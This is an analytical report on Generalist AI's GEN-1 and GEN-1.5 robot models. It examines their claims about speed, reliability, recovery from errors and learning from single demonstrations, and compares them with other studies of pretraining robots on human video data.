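Training only on the fastest demonstrations does little to speed up a robot policy. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) trained a policy on the fastest episodes in DROID, which ran at 1.5 times the pace of the full dataset. That policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on the full dataset.

Playing demonstrated movements back faster creates physical problems. Objects still fall at the same rate when a robot moves faster, as Generalist notes in its essay on physical commonsense. At higher speeds, camera images also blur, and the arm travels further during any delay in the controls. *SAIL* (2025), a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology, reduces some of these problems by slowing down for complicated movements and allowing for delays. It ran real robots at up to 3.2 times the speed of their demonstrations,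 but running faster can make a robot less reliable. In one test, SAIL stacked three cups in 14.71 seconds but succeeded only 40% of the time.

Other methods change the demonstrations before training. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) first trains an ordinary policy and measures how much its predictions vary. It then speeds up the recordings most where predictions vary widely, since many movements would work there, and less during precise steps. Policies trained on the sped-up recordings worked up to three times faster, and some succeeded more often than before.

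Reinforcement learning can reward speed directly. Generalist has not published how GEN-1 did this, but Amin and colleagues describe one way. Their robot receives a reward of −1 for each time step until the task ends, then 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. A separate model, the value function, learns to predict the total future reward, V. For an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps remaining. The software then calculates the advantage of each stretch of movement, which measures how much better it went than expected:

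advantage = rewards during the stretch + V afterwards − V before

Suppose the value function predicts that a phone will take 400 more steps, so V is −400. Fifty steps later, it predicts only 300 more. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. At 50 steps a second, it saved one second. The policy trains on both good and bad movements, and those whose advantage exceeds a threshold are labeled "positive". When the robot works alone, the software gives the policy the "positive" label, which steers it toward the better movements. The robot can therefore learn a faster technique from its own attempts, without a demonstration.

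Amin and colleagues raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded successfully per hour by 50% with two rounds of 300 practice attempts. Doubling the throughput of box assembly took two rounds of 960 attempts, including 360 with human corrections in each round. Even at one minute per attempt, 300 attempts take five hours, so practice on this scale would not fit in GEN-1's advertised hour of robot data.

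A less demanding option is to leave the original policy unchanged. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that controls only how fast the first one runs, with no additional demonstrations.

Generalist AI also credits changes to Harmonic Reasoning and the fast human movements in its pretraining data for GEN-1's speed. People are faster than teleoperated robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites measurements in which pouring took 4.81 seconds by hand and 37.31 seconds through a teleoperated humanoid. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) used human recordings to set the pace for each phase of slower robot demonstrations, and the resulting policies were faster and more reliable. But those recordings showed the same task as the robot demonstrations, whereas Generalist says GEN-1 learned about speed from other tasks.

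Training on fast human data can also make a robot less reliable. The pouring study slowed human movements down before training a robot on them. Skipping this step in a grasping test cut the success rate to a quarter of its previous level. GEN-1's pretraining avoided mixing slow robot recordings with fast human ones, but adaptation to a robot may still have involved slower demonstrations.

### Recovering from mistakes

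Generalist uses "mastery" to mean reliability, speed and "improvisational intelligence" combined, the last being the ability to deal with unexpected situations. Its main example comes from kitting auto parts. If a bump leaves a washer badly placed in the gripper, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, push it partway into its slot to adjust the grip, or use its other hand. Generalist says GEN-1 also recovers when large, flexible objects end up in unusual shapes.

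Such recoveries could account for much of the model's reliability. If the robot fumbled one washer in 20 but recovered from four out of five fumbles, 1% of its attempts would fail. Each recovery would still take time, so the robot could have a high success rate but work at an uneven pace.

Generalist says these behaviours are "well outside the training distribution", which is hard to establish with half a million hours of recordings. People handling small parts often adjust their grip, and the company's data includes mistakes and second attempts. GEN-1 could also have learned some recoveries by dropping things during practice. In its essay, Generalist says more modestly that GEN-0's recoveries went a little beyond what the post-training data would suggest. In one example, the robot nudged a container of mints away from the wall of a bin to make room for its fingers.

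Generalist does not report how often GEN-1 runs into such problems or how often it recovers. An experimenter could measure the recovery rate by displacing the washer in the same way 100 times, then repeat the test with a model that had no pretraining. The closest thing to a public test was the GTC demonstration of GEN-0, where Generalist's staff brought out a hockey stick to show the model's resilience. Because visitors were watching, the company had less room to choose a good take, but it published no success rate.

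### When improvisation is unwelcome

Generalist AI warns that behaviour nobody asked for can be a liability. Its examples of improvisation include shaking a bag to settle an object inside, rearranging misplaced items and reaching for something that falls. Shaking a bag does little harm if it holds bolts but might break glass. A robot that lunges for a falling part could hit a worker who is trying to catch it. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that GEN-1.5 swept up blocks with a banana without being taught to, which a food company might not want its robots to do.

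For this reason, Generalist says the user must define success for each task, including what the robot should not do. The company aims to make its models follow such preferences more precisely but does not describe a method.

A policy can score well under one definition of success and poorly under a stricter one. Amin and colleagues required a robot to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which an earlier policy often failed this test. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the new policy succeeded 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a robot to meet a customer's standard, but this example took far more attempts than would fit in an hour.

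The count of packed phones in GEN-1's run leaves out many things a customer might care about, such as whether the robot pressed too hard on a screen or scratched a case. A phone maker could reject some of the 100 phones even if the robot put every one into its case.

### How many tasks, and how much variety

The six films show only tasks on which GEN-1 did well. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asks what share of attempted tasks reached 99% success, whether Generalist tried longer, more complex tasks, and, if so, whether GEN-1 fell far short of that rate or only just missed it. Generalist comes closest to answering when it acknowledges that some attempted tasks fell short and that some jobs would need even higher success rates or speeds to be useful.

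This selection does not weaken the statistical bound for packing blocks, but it limits what we can infer from it about other tasks. A company that mastered six tasks out of eight could publish the same films as one that mastered six out of 60. For a customer with a new task, that difference would matter much more than whether the robot packs blocks successfully 99.8% or 99.9% of the time.

The runs are also long only because the robot repeats a short job. SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026) describes the model as designed for longer tasks that require complex reasoning over time. Folding 200 boxes does not test that ability, because the robot can start afresh with each box. Making an espresso would be a better test, because a poor grip on the filter holder can cause a failure several steps later.

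Repeating a task many times is weak evidence of how well a robot handles unfamiliar objects. *This Week in Robotic Learning* compares GEN-1's 86 T-shirts with Physical Intelligence's demonstration of folding varied clothes in a home the robot had not seen before, and considers the Physical Intelligence demonstration probably more impressive. Physical Intelligence filmed its robot folding 50 unfamiliar items there. But its model also had difficulty with variety. Diverse laundry was the only task Amin and colleagues tested on which its success rate stayed below about 90%. Generalist does not say how much its T-shirts differed in size and fabric, or whether each started in a different position. If they varied widely, the run of 86 would be better evidence of how GEN-1 would perform in a laundry than its much longer run with blocks.

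## Learning tasks from minutes or seconds of data in GEN-1.5

Generalist argues that more pretraining reduces the data a new task needs. If so, a model with more pretraining than GEN-1 should need less than an hour of data. GEN-1.5, which the company released in August 2026, is a partial test of this. Its pretraining began in parallel with the work on GEN-1 and had run continuously for more than eight months by the announcement. During pretraining, engineers checked how few gradient steps the model needed to learn a new task. Generalist reports that the number fell from hundreds to tens and then to one, after which the team tried using none.

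The model outputs movements at 100 Hz, and its 30 seconds of video memory can hold a complete demonstration of a short task.

### Two ways to adapt the model

Few-step fine-tuning is ordinary fine-tuning stopped after very few gradient steps. After ten steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations averaging six seconds each), GEN-1.5 succeeded 83% of the time on average across ten short tasks. After a single step on one minute of data, it succeeded 66.5% of the time on one held-out task.

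GEN-1.5 can receive a recording of one demonstration of a task, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and then attempt that task without any change to its weights. Generalist calls this physical prompting. It is a form of in-context learning. Similarly, a language model that receives one question with its answer, followed by a second question, will usually answer the second in the same form. GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average, on tasks such as opening zips, unscrewing jars and taking money out of wallets.

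Generalist reports standard deviations of 10 points for prompting and 9 for few-step fine-tuning, presumably across the ten tasks. If so, the 24-point gap between the averages is too large to be due to chance. The company does not say how many attempts it made per task, but it was probably more than five. With only five, chance alone would normally give the prompting results a standard deviation of about 22 points.

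The single-step result is harder to interpret because it comes from one task, so it cannot show that one step works better than a prompt. In some cases, prompting did better than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstration data. The amount of training in a gradient step also varies. Generalist AI found that success rose with larger batches, which average more examples into each step, and with higher learning rates, which make each step bigger.

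### From a recording to a robot's movements

One of the company's examples is opening a pencil pouch. Suppose a person records an eight-second demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers, and an engineer drags the recording into the model's context window, which is the 30 seconds of experience the model takes as input. That leaves 22 seconds for what the robot itself senses.

The robot faces a pouch that may lie at a different angle than in the demonstration. The model's input now contains that demonstration, in which a person succeeds at the task, followed by a sudden jump to the robot's own view. The model predicts the next movements, as it did throughout pretraining. As the robot carries them out, new images replace the robot's oldest ones in the input, while the demonstration stays.

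The skill lasts only while the recording is in the model's context window. *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026) distinguishes this from persistent learning, which changes the model's weights. An engineer can save the recording and reload it, but it takes up part of the robot's memory each time.

A single recording also doesn't show which details the robot should copy. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple*, call this prompt ambiguity. If a person lifts a mug by the handle, using the handle may or may not matter. Li and colleagues chose training examples to make their policy copy the kind of action, the choice of object, the order of steps and the grip, but ignore the person's speed and the object's exact position. Generalist has not described a rule for what GEN-1.5 should copy or ignore, so a user who cares about the handle can't be sure that one demonstration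 will convey it.

### How much the demonstration contributes

Generalist has not published how often GEN-1.5 completes the ten tasks without a demonstration in its context window. With a closed pouch in front of its two grippers, the model may open it anyway, because there is little else to do. If it did so half the time, the demonstration would add much less than the 59% success rate suggests.

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *Introducing S1* (2026), Skild AI's announcement of a rival robot model. Fan writes that with enough data, a model "just knows" what to do in a scene similar to those in its training data. Whether in-context learning truly works therefore depends on how far the test is from that data.

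In the company's film of two prompts in a row, staff prompt the model to unzip the pouch, then to take money out of it. The film does not settle whether the model uses its prompts, because reaching for the money is an obvious next move once the pouch is open, and a model that ignored the second prompt might do it anyway. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), recommends a stricter test, in which the scene stays the same and only the demonstration changes. With a marker and a cup on the table, for example, one demonstration could show the marker going into the cup and another the cup being moved aside. Only a model that uses the demonstration would reliably do the task it was shown.

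Other groups have compared success with and without a demonstration on their own systems. Li and colleagues used a policy they had trained to follow videos. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) and *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as a robot controller.

| Study | Test | Without a demonstration | With a demonstration |
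|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Familiar tasks in simulation | 62% | 72% |
| Li and colleagues | Seven new tasks in simulation | 26% | 66% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Picking up a towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Picking up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| *An Unexpected Robot Policy* | 340 episodes per condition | 22.9% | 17.9% with images and arm movements; 12.9% with text |

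In Li and colleagues' tests, the video added 10 points on familiar tasks and 40 on new ones, which fits Fan's argument. The towel and notebook results come from only three attempts each. The larger test of the same model showed no benefit, possibly because the robot struggled with precision rather than with understanding the task.

It is unclear how familiar GEN-1.5's tasks were to the model. Generalist says it did not put them into the pretraining data in advance, but it also chose its prompts without regard to what that data contained. Recordings from thousands of homes very likely include zips and jars. In some cases, prompting worked better than several gradient steps on the same data. This is some indirect evidence that the model uses its prompts, since the result would be surprising if it ignored them.

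### Combined prompts, simulators and bare hands

Staff also put two separate recordings in the window, one of opening the pouch and one of taking out the money. GEN-1.5 performed both tasks in sequence and added movements that appeared in neither recording, such as changing its grip between the two tasks. In principle, a user could build longer jobs from a library of short recordings, but the window limits how many recordings can be combined. Two 12-second demonstrations leave only six seconds for the robot's own observations, so it could lose track of what it has already done.

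In another test, the demonstration came from a simulator. A scripted program, a trained policy or a person steering a simulated robot can produce one. GEN-1.5's pretraining contained no simulated data, but the real robot still performed the task, including with different hands and with objects of other sizes in new positions. When this works, nobody has to record a physical demonstration.

Sometimes the robot could also copy a person who demonstrated the task with bare hands in front of its cameras. This is probably harder than copying a recording from a handheld gripper, because a hand looks and moves differently from a gripper and the images do not come with matching gripper movements.

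The films show that each of these three abilities is possible, but Generalist AI gives no success rates, so users can't tell how often they work.

### New tools and obstacles

The most widely reported GEN-1.5 result involved fine-tuning rather than prompting. Engineers trained the model on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl, then replaced the brush with a banana or a dustpan. The robot swept with the banana, but with the dustpan it changed its approach, getting the block onto the pan and tipping it into the bowl.

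Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, wrote that the model had never seen these tools before. Generalist claims only that, to the best of its knowledge, the pretraining data contains no dustpan used in this way. The company searched its text labels, so it would have missed a brief use that nobody had labelled.

After one gradient step on recordings of a block being placed in an open bowl, the model removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl and sometimes put it back. When a Lego brick stuck to one gripper, the robot pulled it off with the other. A model fine-tuned to open jars also opened cups and bottles.

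Generalist says this improvisation is stronger with fewer gradient steps, presumably because a lightly trained model stays closer to the broad range of behaviour it learned in pretraining. Users would then face a trade-off, since more training on a task usually makes a policy more reliable at it. Some models trained only to put one block in one bowl also began sorting blocks by colour.

### What ten gradient steps change

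GEN-1.5's weights change by less than 0.15% after ten steps of fine-tuning. Generalist AI takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly reconfigures the model's existing knowledge instead of building new representations. The company compares it to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

The small change is weak evidence for this interpretation by itself, since so few steps cannot move the weights far. The 83% success rate after such a small change makes it plausible. A model could hardly learn to open jars from scratch in ten steps, so most of that ability must come from pretraining. The success rate before the first step would show how much the ten steps added, but Generalist has not published it.

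The company also found that fine-tuning moved the weights in a different direction for each task. This could mean that the model learned something specific to each task, but in a model with billions of weights, even random changes would almost always point in different directions. A more informative test would be to repeat the fine-tuning on fresh recordings of the same tasks. If the updates for opening jars resembled one another more than they resembled the updates for zips, they would reflect the task and not just chance.

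### Why prompting might work

GEN-1.5 trained on continuous stretches of activity with no demonstrations spliced in, so its training data contained nothing like the jump from a recording to the robot's view. Generalist does not know why the model can handle this jump, but offers two hypotheses, both from research on language models.

A few activities are very common and many are rare, but a rare activity tends to occur several times close together. For example, someone who seldom handles washers may handle thirty in a row. A model cannot learn every rare activity thoroughly in its weights, so it predicts better if it also uses what has just happened.

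The other hypothesis is that physical work is repetitive. When a person tightens a row of bolts, the first bolt is in effect a demonstration for the second, and pretraining rewards a model that continues the pattern. According to 华尔街见闻, Fan also thinks repetition is probably important, along with the mistakes people make and recover from as they work.

According to Huang and colleagues, any explanation has to involve training on similar scenes that call for different actions. If the current scene already determines the right action, a model can predict well without using earlier events and may never learn to use them. Their survey cites an experiment in which researchers trained a drawing system, Behavior Prompting Policy, on a fixed total of 10,000 demonstrations while varying the number of tasks. Average error fell from 9.5 pixels with 500 tasks to 3.4 with 2,000. The result suggests that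 the variety in Generalist's corpus could matter more than its hours, but unlike GEN-1.5, the drawing system was trained on demonstrations paired with attempts.

Most comparable robot systems needed such training. The roboticist Chris Paxton writes in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026) that the ability does not seem to arise naturally in robots as it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it. If Generalist's account is right, GEN-1.5 is an exception. The company could test the repetition hypothesis by pretraining a smaller model on recordings cut so that no stretch shows the same action twice, but it has not reported such an experiment.

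### Reactions and a rival model

According to 华尔街见闻, Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and said GEN-1.5 was the best result so far. Fan was cautiously optimistic but not disinterested, since NVIDIA has invested in Generalist. Radical Ventures reported that researchers at several leading laboratories had called the release the "GPT-3 moment for robotics".

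Generalist compares GEN-1.5 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which made learning from examples in the prompt widely known. By Generalist's figures, GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% with one example and up to about 65% with around 100. Those averages covered a broad set of language tests, while GEN-1.5's similar-looking results of 59% and 83% came from ten short physical tasks that Generalist chose itself.

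Skild AI announced its model S1 later in August. Unlike GEN-1.5, S1 was trained explicitly for in-context learning, on episodes in which only a demonstration specified the task. It can follow a single video to do tasks lasting up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said these were not "three-second, four-second tasks" (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*). Skild AI wrote in a post that concurrent work, including Generalist's, was largely limited to tasks that were short or already present in pretraining.

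S1's 66% success rate on unseen tasks does not show that it is more reliable than GEN-1.5, because Skild counted success per step, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If a job had ten independent steps at 66% each, the robot would finish it unaided less than 2% of the time. Skild's scaling results are more relevant to Generalist's argument. As Skild increased the pretraining data from 1,000 to 100,000 hours, success on unseen tasks rose from 1% to 66% with a demonstration, but only from 0% to 9% with a spoken or written instruction. This supports the idea that scale makes demonstrations more useful, at least in a model that trains on them.

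As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have tested GEN-1.5. Later papers cite the company's results without replicating them. *Any2Act* (2026), a November paper on a related method, names GEN-1.5 and S1 as industrial systems that perform new tasks from one demonstration, but its table of comparable methods covers only open-source policies.

### How GEN-1.5 compares with GEN-1

| | GEN-1 | GEN-1.5, few-step fine-tuning | GEN-1.5, prompting |
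|---|---|---|---|
| Task data | About one hour of robot data, plus any human task data | Five minutes | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds |
| Training on the task | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and human guidance | Ten gradient steps | None |
| Average success | 99% on three tasks | 83% on ten tasks | 59% on ten tasks |
| Failures in 100 attempts | 1 | 17 | 41 |

With five minutes of data instead of GEN-1's hour, GEN-1.5 failed far more often, even though opening a jar involves fewer steps than servicing a vacuum. At an 83% success rate, the robot would complete ten attempts in a row about 16% of the time. At 59%, it would do so about once in 200 tries. Generalist calls prompted skills more brittle than fine-tuned ones and treats them as a starting point for further training.

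The two models' data requirements are not directly comparable either, because Generalist AI counted only robot data in GEN-1's hour. The five minutes of brush recordings for GEN-1.5 came from people, so counted the same way, that task needed no robot data. The company does not say whether the ten tasks behind the averages also needed none, or whether GEN-1.5's pretraining excluded robot data as GEN-1's did.

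Generalist has not published a direct comparison of the two models fine-tuned on the same five minutes of jar opening, or on a full hour. GEN-1 might also have done well on these tasks after five minutes of data, in which case the improvement would come mostly from choosing easier tasks. The number of gradient steps fell during GEN-1.5's pretraining, which suggests a real gain, but the company has not released the underlying success rates.

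Skild's experiments suggest that early competence may require far less data than high reliability. With one demonstration in its prompt, S1 reached 66% on unseen tasks. A version instructed in language needed about 380 training demonstrations to match this, and reached only 86% with 2,000. GEN-1.5 could still help produce a reliable policy sooner by making early practice on the robot more productive, but Generalist has not reported reaching 99% on any of the ten tasks after starting from a prompt.

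## What other groups found when they pretrained on human data

Several other groups have trained robots on recordings of people and published more detail about their experiments than Generalist has. Their results can show whether more human data reduces the robot data a task needs, and whether Generalist was right to leave robot data out of pretraining, but they cannot confirm GEN-1's figures.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) added recordings of people to the training data for a robot model from Physical Intelligence. *EgoScale*, led by NVIDIA, followed in February 2026. Juncheng Ma led two studies with a group from Peking University and other institutions. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared pretraining on human data with pretraining on robot data, and *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026)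 extended the work to 50,000 hours of human video. In November, *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed while increasing the human data. The largest dataset belongs to Dyna Robotics, whose robots work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. The company trained its Dyna-2 model on a million hours of video, according to gmagazine's summary of its technical report.

Most of these groups used a world-action model (WAM), which learns to predict both future video of the scene and the robot's movements. A WAM usually starts from a model that can already generate video.

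| Study | Human video | Model | Robot | Robot data for adaptation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours, added during fine-tuning | VLA | Two-armed, fixed and mobile | Recordings of similar tasks, half of the training mix | Scores 10 to 39 points higher than with robot data alone |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | VLA | Two-armed, with 22-joint hands | 20 or 100 demonstrations per task | Average task score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
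| *HumanScale* | 100 to 5,000 hours | WAM | Two-armed AgiBot | 100 demonstrations for each of 15 tasks | Prediction error on new tasks fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204 |
| Dyna-2 (gmagazine) | 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours | WAM | Three types | Up to 10 hours per task | Average task score rose from 20% to 53% |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 50,000 hours | WAM | Two-armed, simulated | 50 demonstrations per task | Success in heavily altered scenes rose from 21.5% to 42.9% |
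| *EgoStudy* | About 18 to 1,850 hours | VLA and WAM | Simulated, in kitchens | About 350 hours in pretraining, then the simulator's own dataset | Success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% (VLA) and from 39.6% to 45.4% (WAM) |

### Bare hands and grippers

These studies mainly used first-person video of bare hands, so software had to estimate movements that a handheld gripper records more directly. Kareer and colleagues put a camera on each data collector's head and tested smaller ones on the wrists. Their software tracked the head's movement and located 17 points on each hand, then combined points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger into a pose that stood in for the robot gripper's. They did not estimate how far open the equivalent gripper would be, because that is hard to judge while a hand is holding something. The model therefore had to learn when to open and close its grippers from robot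 data alone.

*Open-HumanWAM* estimates the opening from d, the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

opening = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

The software limits the result to between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). If 1 centimetre counts as closed and 9 as open, fingertips 5 centimetres apart give a value of 0.5. A hand gripping a phone can give the same value as a hand held around it without touching it. UMI's soft fingers avoid some of this ambiguity because they bend under pressure.

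Bare-hand video also needs heavy filtering. Open-HumanWAM started with about 104,000 hours and kept 50,000 after removing idle stretches, poorly visible hands and tracking errors. Datasets also differ in how they orient the wrist's axes. In a test with 1,000 hours from four sources, converting all the movements to one convention raised success in heavily altered scenes from 18.0% to 26.4%. Generalist probably avoids much of this work because it builds its own recording devices.

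Using the same cameras in pretraining and robot training also matters. One version of the Open-HumanWAM model was pretrained with only a head camera. When the researchers added wrist cameras during robot training, its success rate with new backgrounds fell from 46% to 33 or 34%, depending on the design. Another version of the model lost much less. Generalist's devices resemble its robot grippers, which should reduce this problem.

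Recording people with bare hands lets them work normally. Kareer and colleagues argue that handheld devices hinder the people using them, and the UMI team's speed tests also suggest this. Neither Kareer's group nor Generalist has published a comparison of the same model pretrained on equal hours of each kind of recording.

Bare-hand video is therefore easier to collect but harder to transfer to a robot, so good results with it are encouraging for Generalist. Xiaomi's 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings are closer to GEN-1's data, and prediction error also fell with more of them.

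### Whether more human data makes better robots

The EgoScale team pretrained models on five amounts of video and fine-tuned each one on five difficult tasks. These included sorting cards, picking up fruit with tongs and moving liquid with a syringe. Scores more than doubled between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. The team also measured prediction error on held-out human video and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data:

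L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

The fit has an R² of 0.9983, so the line accounts for almost all the variation between the points, but there are only five points. The paper also defines D in hours, which would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, and that is impossible. The values make sense if D is in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by about 0.002, and with these rounded constants the error reaches zero at about three million hours. The error must start to fall more slowly before then, so the line cannot predict results for much larger datasets.

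Dyna Robotics fitted power laws like Generalist's but, unlike Generalist, published the exponents. According to gmagazine, error fell in proportion to D^(−0.0184) on held-out human video and D^(−0.0713) on recordings from robots absent from pretraining, where D is the amount of pretraining data. Even at the faster rate, halving the error would take about 17,000 times as much data. If GEN-0's exponent were also −0.0713, growing its corpus from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would cut prediction error by only about 4%.

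When Dyna increased its data a thousandfold, error on human video fell by only 12%, but the average robot score rose from 20% to 53%. This supports Generalist's assumption that adding data is worthwhile even when error falls slowly.

Dyna's last tenfold increase, from 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours, is especially relevant because GEN-1's corpus lies within that range. The average score rose from 45% to 53%, but most of the gain came from turning a key in a lockbox, which the robot never did with 100,000 hours of pretraining or less and did 90% of the time with a million. topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, expects this to be the result people quote. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox added more than 6 of the 8 points, and the other 13 tasks improved by only about 2 points on average. On five of the 14 tasks, the model with the most data was not the best.

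In its August 2026 press release, Dyna Robotics calls its result the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". EgoScale had reported a scaling law for human video six months earlier, although it measured error on people rather than robots. Dyna has released no model weights, so outsiders cannot rerun its tests.

### Familiar and altered scenes

*Open-HumanWAM* measured success directly on 50 simulated tasks, with 2,500 attempts for each figure. The robot's demonstrations all came from one plain scene. The researchers then tested it in that scene, with new backgrounds and table surfaces, and with changes to the lighting, clutter and table height as well. These are the results for the stronger of two versions of the model:

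| Human video in pretraining | Familiar scene | New backgrounds | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 87–89% | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 87–89% | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 87–89% | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Human video greatly improved success in altered scenes but made almost no difference in the familiar one. Success in the altered scenes rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video and was still rising at 50,000 hours.

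The result in the familiar scene adds to the doubts about Generalist's unpretrained baseline, which succeeded only 19% of the time. The model with no human video in this study reached 87.9%. Its tasks were simulated and easier, but it had also started from a video generator, so it had already learned a lot about how objects look and move. If Generalist's baseline had also started from one, the benefit of Generalist's human recordings might have looked smaller.

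In the same paper, a physical robot stacked cups, folded towels, stored objects in a drawer and tidied a desk after 50 demonstrations of each task. Pretraining on human video raised its average success from 57.5% to 87.5% in familiar conditions, and from 2.5% to 67.5% when the researchers changed the tablecloth or lighting. Each average covers only 40 attempts, but gains this large are unlikely to be chance.

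The earlier HumanScale trials show the same pattern on three other tasks. Human pretraining raised success from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from zero to 90% with new ones. These results are consistent with Generalist's claim that recordings of people can prepare a model for a robot. They also suggest that human pretraining may help most when conditions change, but Generalist has published no success rates for changed conditions.

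Dyna-2 and its predecessor both met Dyna's production criteria nearly 100% of the time in the company's own facilities, according to gmagazine. At customer sites that neither model had seen, Dyna-2 met them 87% of the time and the older model 46%. Good results in a developer's own workspace are therefore weak evidence of how a robot will perform elsewhere.

### Variety and movement labels

*Open-HumanWAM* gives better evidence that data diversity matters than Generalist's own scores do. The group built two sets of video at each of several sizes, all from the same 5,000 hours. At 100 hours, one set covered 62 tasks in 222 scenes, and the other covered 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes.

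Success rose faster when variety grew along with the hours than when only the hours grew. For new backgrounds, the difference was 4.73 points for each tenfold increase in data. Both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper slope mostly reflects lower success with the small, narrow sets. The fitted slopes imply that success was about 8 points higher with 100 varied hours than with 100 narrow ones.

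Yuan and colleagues found an even larger effect on prediction error. The model pretrained on a single dataset of tabletop tasks had 2.8 to 5.7 times the error of the one pretrained on a similar amount of mixed video. Robot data may explain part of that gap, because the paper contradicts itself about whether both models trained on it. Still, both studies suggest that a corpus's size in hours is a poor measure of its value.

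Generalist objects to ordinary video because it lacks movement data. Open-HumanWAM tested the value of such data by pretraining on the same 1,000 hours of video with different amounts of hand-movement data. With video alone, the later success rate against new backgrounds was 13.0%. It rose to 34.8% when half the video also had movement labels.

Dyna, however, found that adding 50,000 hours of plain video to 50,000 hours of movement-labelled data cut prediction error on unseen robots from 0.340 to 0.120. Error on people did not improve, so the plain video seems to have helped specifically with the transfer from human to robot bodies. Movement-labelled data may be necessary at first, with cheap plain video useful as a later addition. If so, plain video would be a useful source of data that Generalist plays down by emphasizing physical recordings.

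### Where human data helped less

*EgoStudy* reports much smaller gains. Yuan and colleagues always drew 75% of their training examples from people and 25% from robots, so a larger human dataset added variety without reducing how much the model trained on robot data. Making the human dataset 100 times larger cut the error in predicting the robot's wrist position by 10 to 20%. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger position did not improve consistently.

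Success in simulation rose by 5.5 points for the VLA and 5.8 for the WAM. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so chance alone could produce differences that large. The models had already trained on recordings from the robots used in the tests, which may have reduced the benefit of the human data.

The researchers suspect that errors in hand tracking hide small finger movements. *EgoScale* offers some evidence that finger data can still help. When its team removed finger movements from pretraining and kept only wrist movements, the robot gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. The results may differ because of scale. EgoStudy's largest set had about 1,850 hours of human video, and EgoScale's models trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours soon stopped improving or got worse on held-out video.

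Generalist's standard gripper only opens and closes, so errors in finger tracking should affect GEN-1 less. It still has to learn how people rotate their wrists, which matters when a robot tilts a phone under the lip of its case. Generalist has not published separate error figures for position, rotation and grip, so outsiders cannot tell whether its data avoids the problem.

The studies also disagree about how the starting model affects the gains from human data. Yuan and colleagues found that a WAM built on a video generator with 5 billion parameters improved little with more human data, while one with 14 billion improved steadily. But *Open-HumanWAM* used the same 5-billion-parameter generator and found clear gains up to 50,000 hours. Differences in filtering, the kind of hand or the amount of data could explain this. None of these groups pretrained a model almost entirely from random weights,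 as Generalist did, so their results don't show whether GEN-1 would have learned more if it had started from an existing pretrained model.

### How much robot data pretraining saves

*Open-HumanWAM* reports the closest published test of Generalist's central claim. It compares models pretrained with 0, 500 and 5,000 hours of human video, each fine-tuned on 5, 10, 25 or 50 robot demonstrations per simulated task. With 10 demonstrations, success in the familiar scene was 34.5% without human video, 44.2% with 500 hours and 50.1% with 5,000.

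Pretraining saved more robot data when the backgrounds were new. With 5 demonstrations, the model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video beat the model trained without human video on 50, a saving of at least tenfold, though at a success rate below 38%. In the familiar scene the saving was less than fivefold, because the pretrained model reached 50.1% with 10 demonstrations, well below the other model's 69.5% with 50. The amount of robot data that pretraining saves therefore depends on the test and on the success rate a developer wants.

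In the same experiment, a model given ten times as much human video did better on new backgrounds with half the demonstrations (42.0% with 25, compared with 37.9% with 50). Generalist claims a tenfold saving between GEN-0 and GEN-1, but GEN-1's corpus was less than twice the size of GEN-0's. If the same relationship held, extra recordings alone could not explain the saving.

Other groups also report learning from very little robot data. After about 10 minutes of demonstrations, Dyna-2 unscrewed bottle caps half the time, compared with 10% of the time for the version with the least pretraining. *EgoScale* reports success rates of 88% for folding a shirt and 55% for unscrewing bottles after a single robot demonstration of each task.

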